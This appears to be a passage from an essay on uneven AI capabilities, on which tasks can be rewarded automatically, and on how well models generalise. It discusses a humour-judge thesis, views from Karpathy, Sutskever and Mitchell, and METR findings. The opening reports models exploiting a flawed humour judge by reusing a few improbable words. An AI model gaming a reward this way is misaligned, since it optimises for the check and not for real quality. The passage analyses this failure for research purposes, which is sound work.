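A second task, changing one word of a news headline to make it funny, shows more clearly that the judge had learned that an out-of-place word can be funny but couldn't detect whether the word made a new kind of sense. In a headline about Florida politics, someone had replaced "Florida" with "tree". People rated the result 0.4 out of 3, and the judge predicted 2.94. In another, a butler brought Donald Trump a comb instead of a Coke, which people rated 2.6 and the judge 0.23. These examples come from the judge's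 25 worst errors, so they don't show how often it failed.

The reward for surprise was meant to encourage originality, but models trained with it used a smaller range of replacement words on this task than before. They had learned to reuse a few words that were improbable in almost any context.

Lange's reward meets all of Karpathy's conditions. The model could start again, it could make many attempts, and a program supplied the reward. But the reward lacked one property on Wei's list, a close match between the check and quality. A judge that made only random errors might still have been useful, because such errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. Consistent errors are worse because training steers the model towards answers the judge wrongly rewards.

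The thesis doesn't rule out a humour reward, and a stronger judge that could interpret the cultural references might provide a usable one. The model and the judge were small, and both relied mainly on written descriptions of the cartoons. A variant that took the images as input did no better, but it was even smaller, with two billion parameters. The raters were mostly under 30, and many didn't like the magazine's style of humour. When Lange asked whether they had found at least one caption funny for every cartoon, 62% of those who answered said no. HumorGen's high place in the joke tournament doesn't settle whether a humour reward can work, because one of the model judges had also chosen its training jokes.

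### How far skills carry over to other tasks

Karpathy's argument depends on how well models generalise, or apply what they have learned to tasks that differ from their training. If they generalised perfectly, practice at coding would also improve their jokes, and it wouldn't matter much which tasks a program could check.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Melanie Mitchell, who quotes him in The Yale Review, agrees that such failures are a central part of jaggedness. One of her examples comes from a 2025 study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The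 answer is still 190, because the smaller kiwis count too. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

Mitchell also mentions that GPT-4 did extremely well on questions from a programming test that were published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. GPT-4 had probably seen the earlier questions, or very similar ones. She thinks language models differ from people partly because they learn by passively predicting the next token, while people learn by seeking out information and acting on the world.

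That description fits pretraining better than it fits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results. Mitchell's examples also come from models that newer ones have surpassed. But more recent evidence supports her. The small model that Rivadeneira Quintero trained on sums of up to 12 digits did well at those lengths but failed completely on much longer ones. A person who can add 12-digit numbers on paper can add 30-digit ones by the same method. The model learned from example answers, however, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have worked better on longer sums.

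Karpathy's view is less absolute than Sutskever's. When the podcast host asked whether getting better at code makes models better at everything else, Karpathy replied that this might be happening a little, but "not a satisfying amount". He compared working with a model to talking to a brilliant doctoral student and a ten-year-old at the same time. The host objected that people can be very good at mathematics and still tell terrible jokes. Karpathy accepted this, but he thinks people's abilities are more closely linked than models' are.

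This is an experienced user's impression, and comparing released models can't confirm it because developers change the data, model size and training methods all at once. A controlled experiment would take two identical copies of a model, give one extra reinforcement learning on code alone, and then test both on jokes, sums and other tasks left out of that training. Repeating the tests with written reasoning switched off would be useful, because a model that has only learned to check its working more carefully may score better on many tasks without knowing any more about them.

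In more recent work from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that models are getting better at work relevant to AI research, including tasks that are hard to score (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026).

Models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its earlier ones. For one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work.

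These findings are compatible, because a skill can improve and still be far behind. They support Karpathy's prediction that tasks without an easy check will lag. But models are getting better at work that is hard to reward automatically, which counts against the stronger claim that they can't improve at such tasks, and against a simple reading of Sutskever's remark.

METR's results can't show why. Skills from coding and mathematics may be carrying over, or laboratories may have found ways to reward good judgement, for example by having one model grade another against written criteria. METR chose its tasks for their relevance to AI research, which laboratories have strong reasons to automate. Progress on those tasks is weak evidence that models will get better at jokes, because laboratories don't have the same reason to train models to joke.
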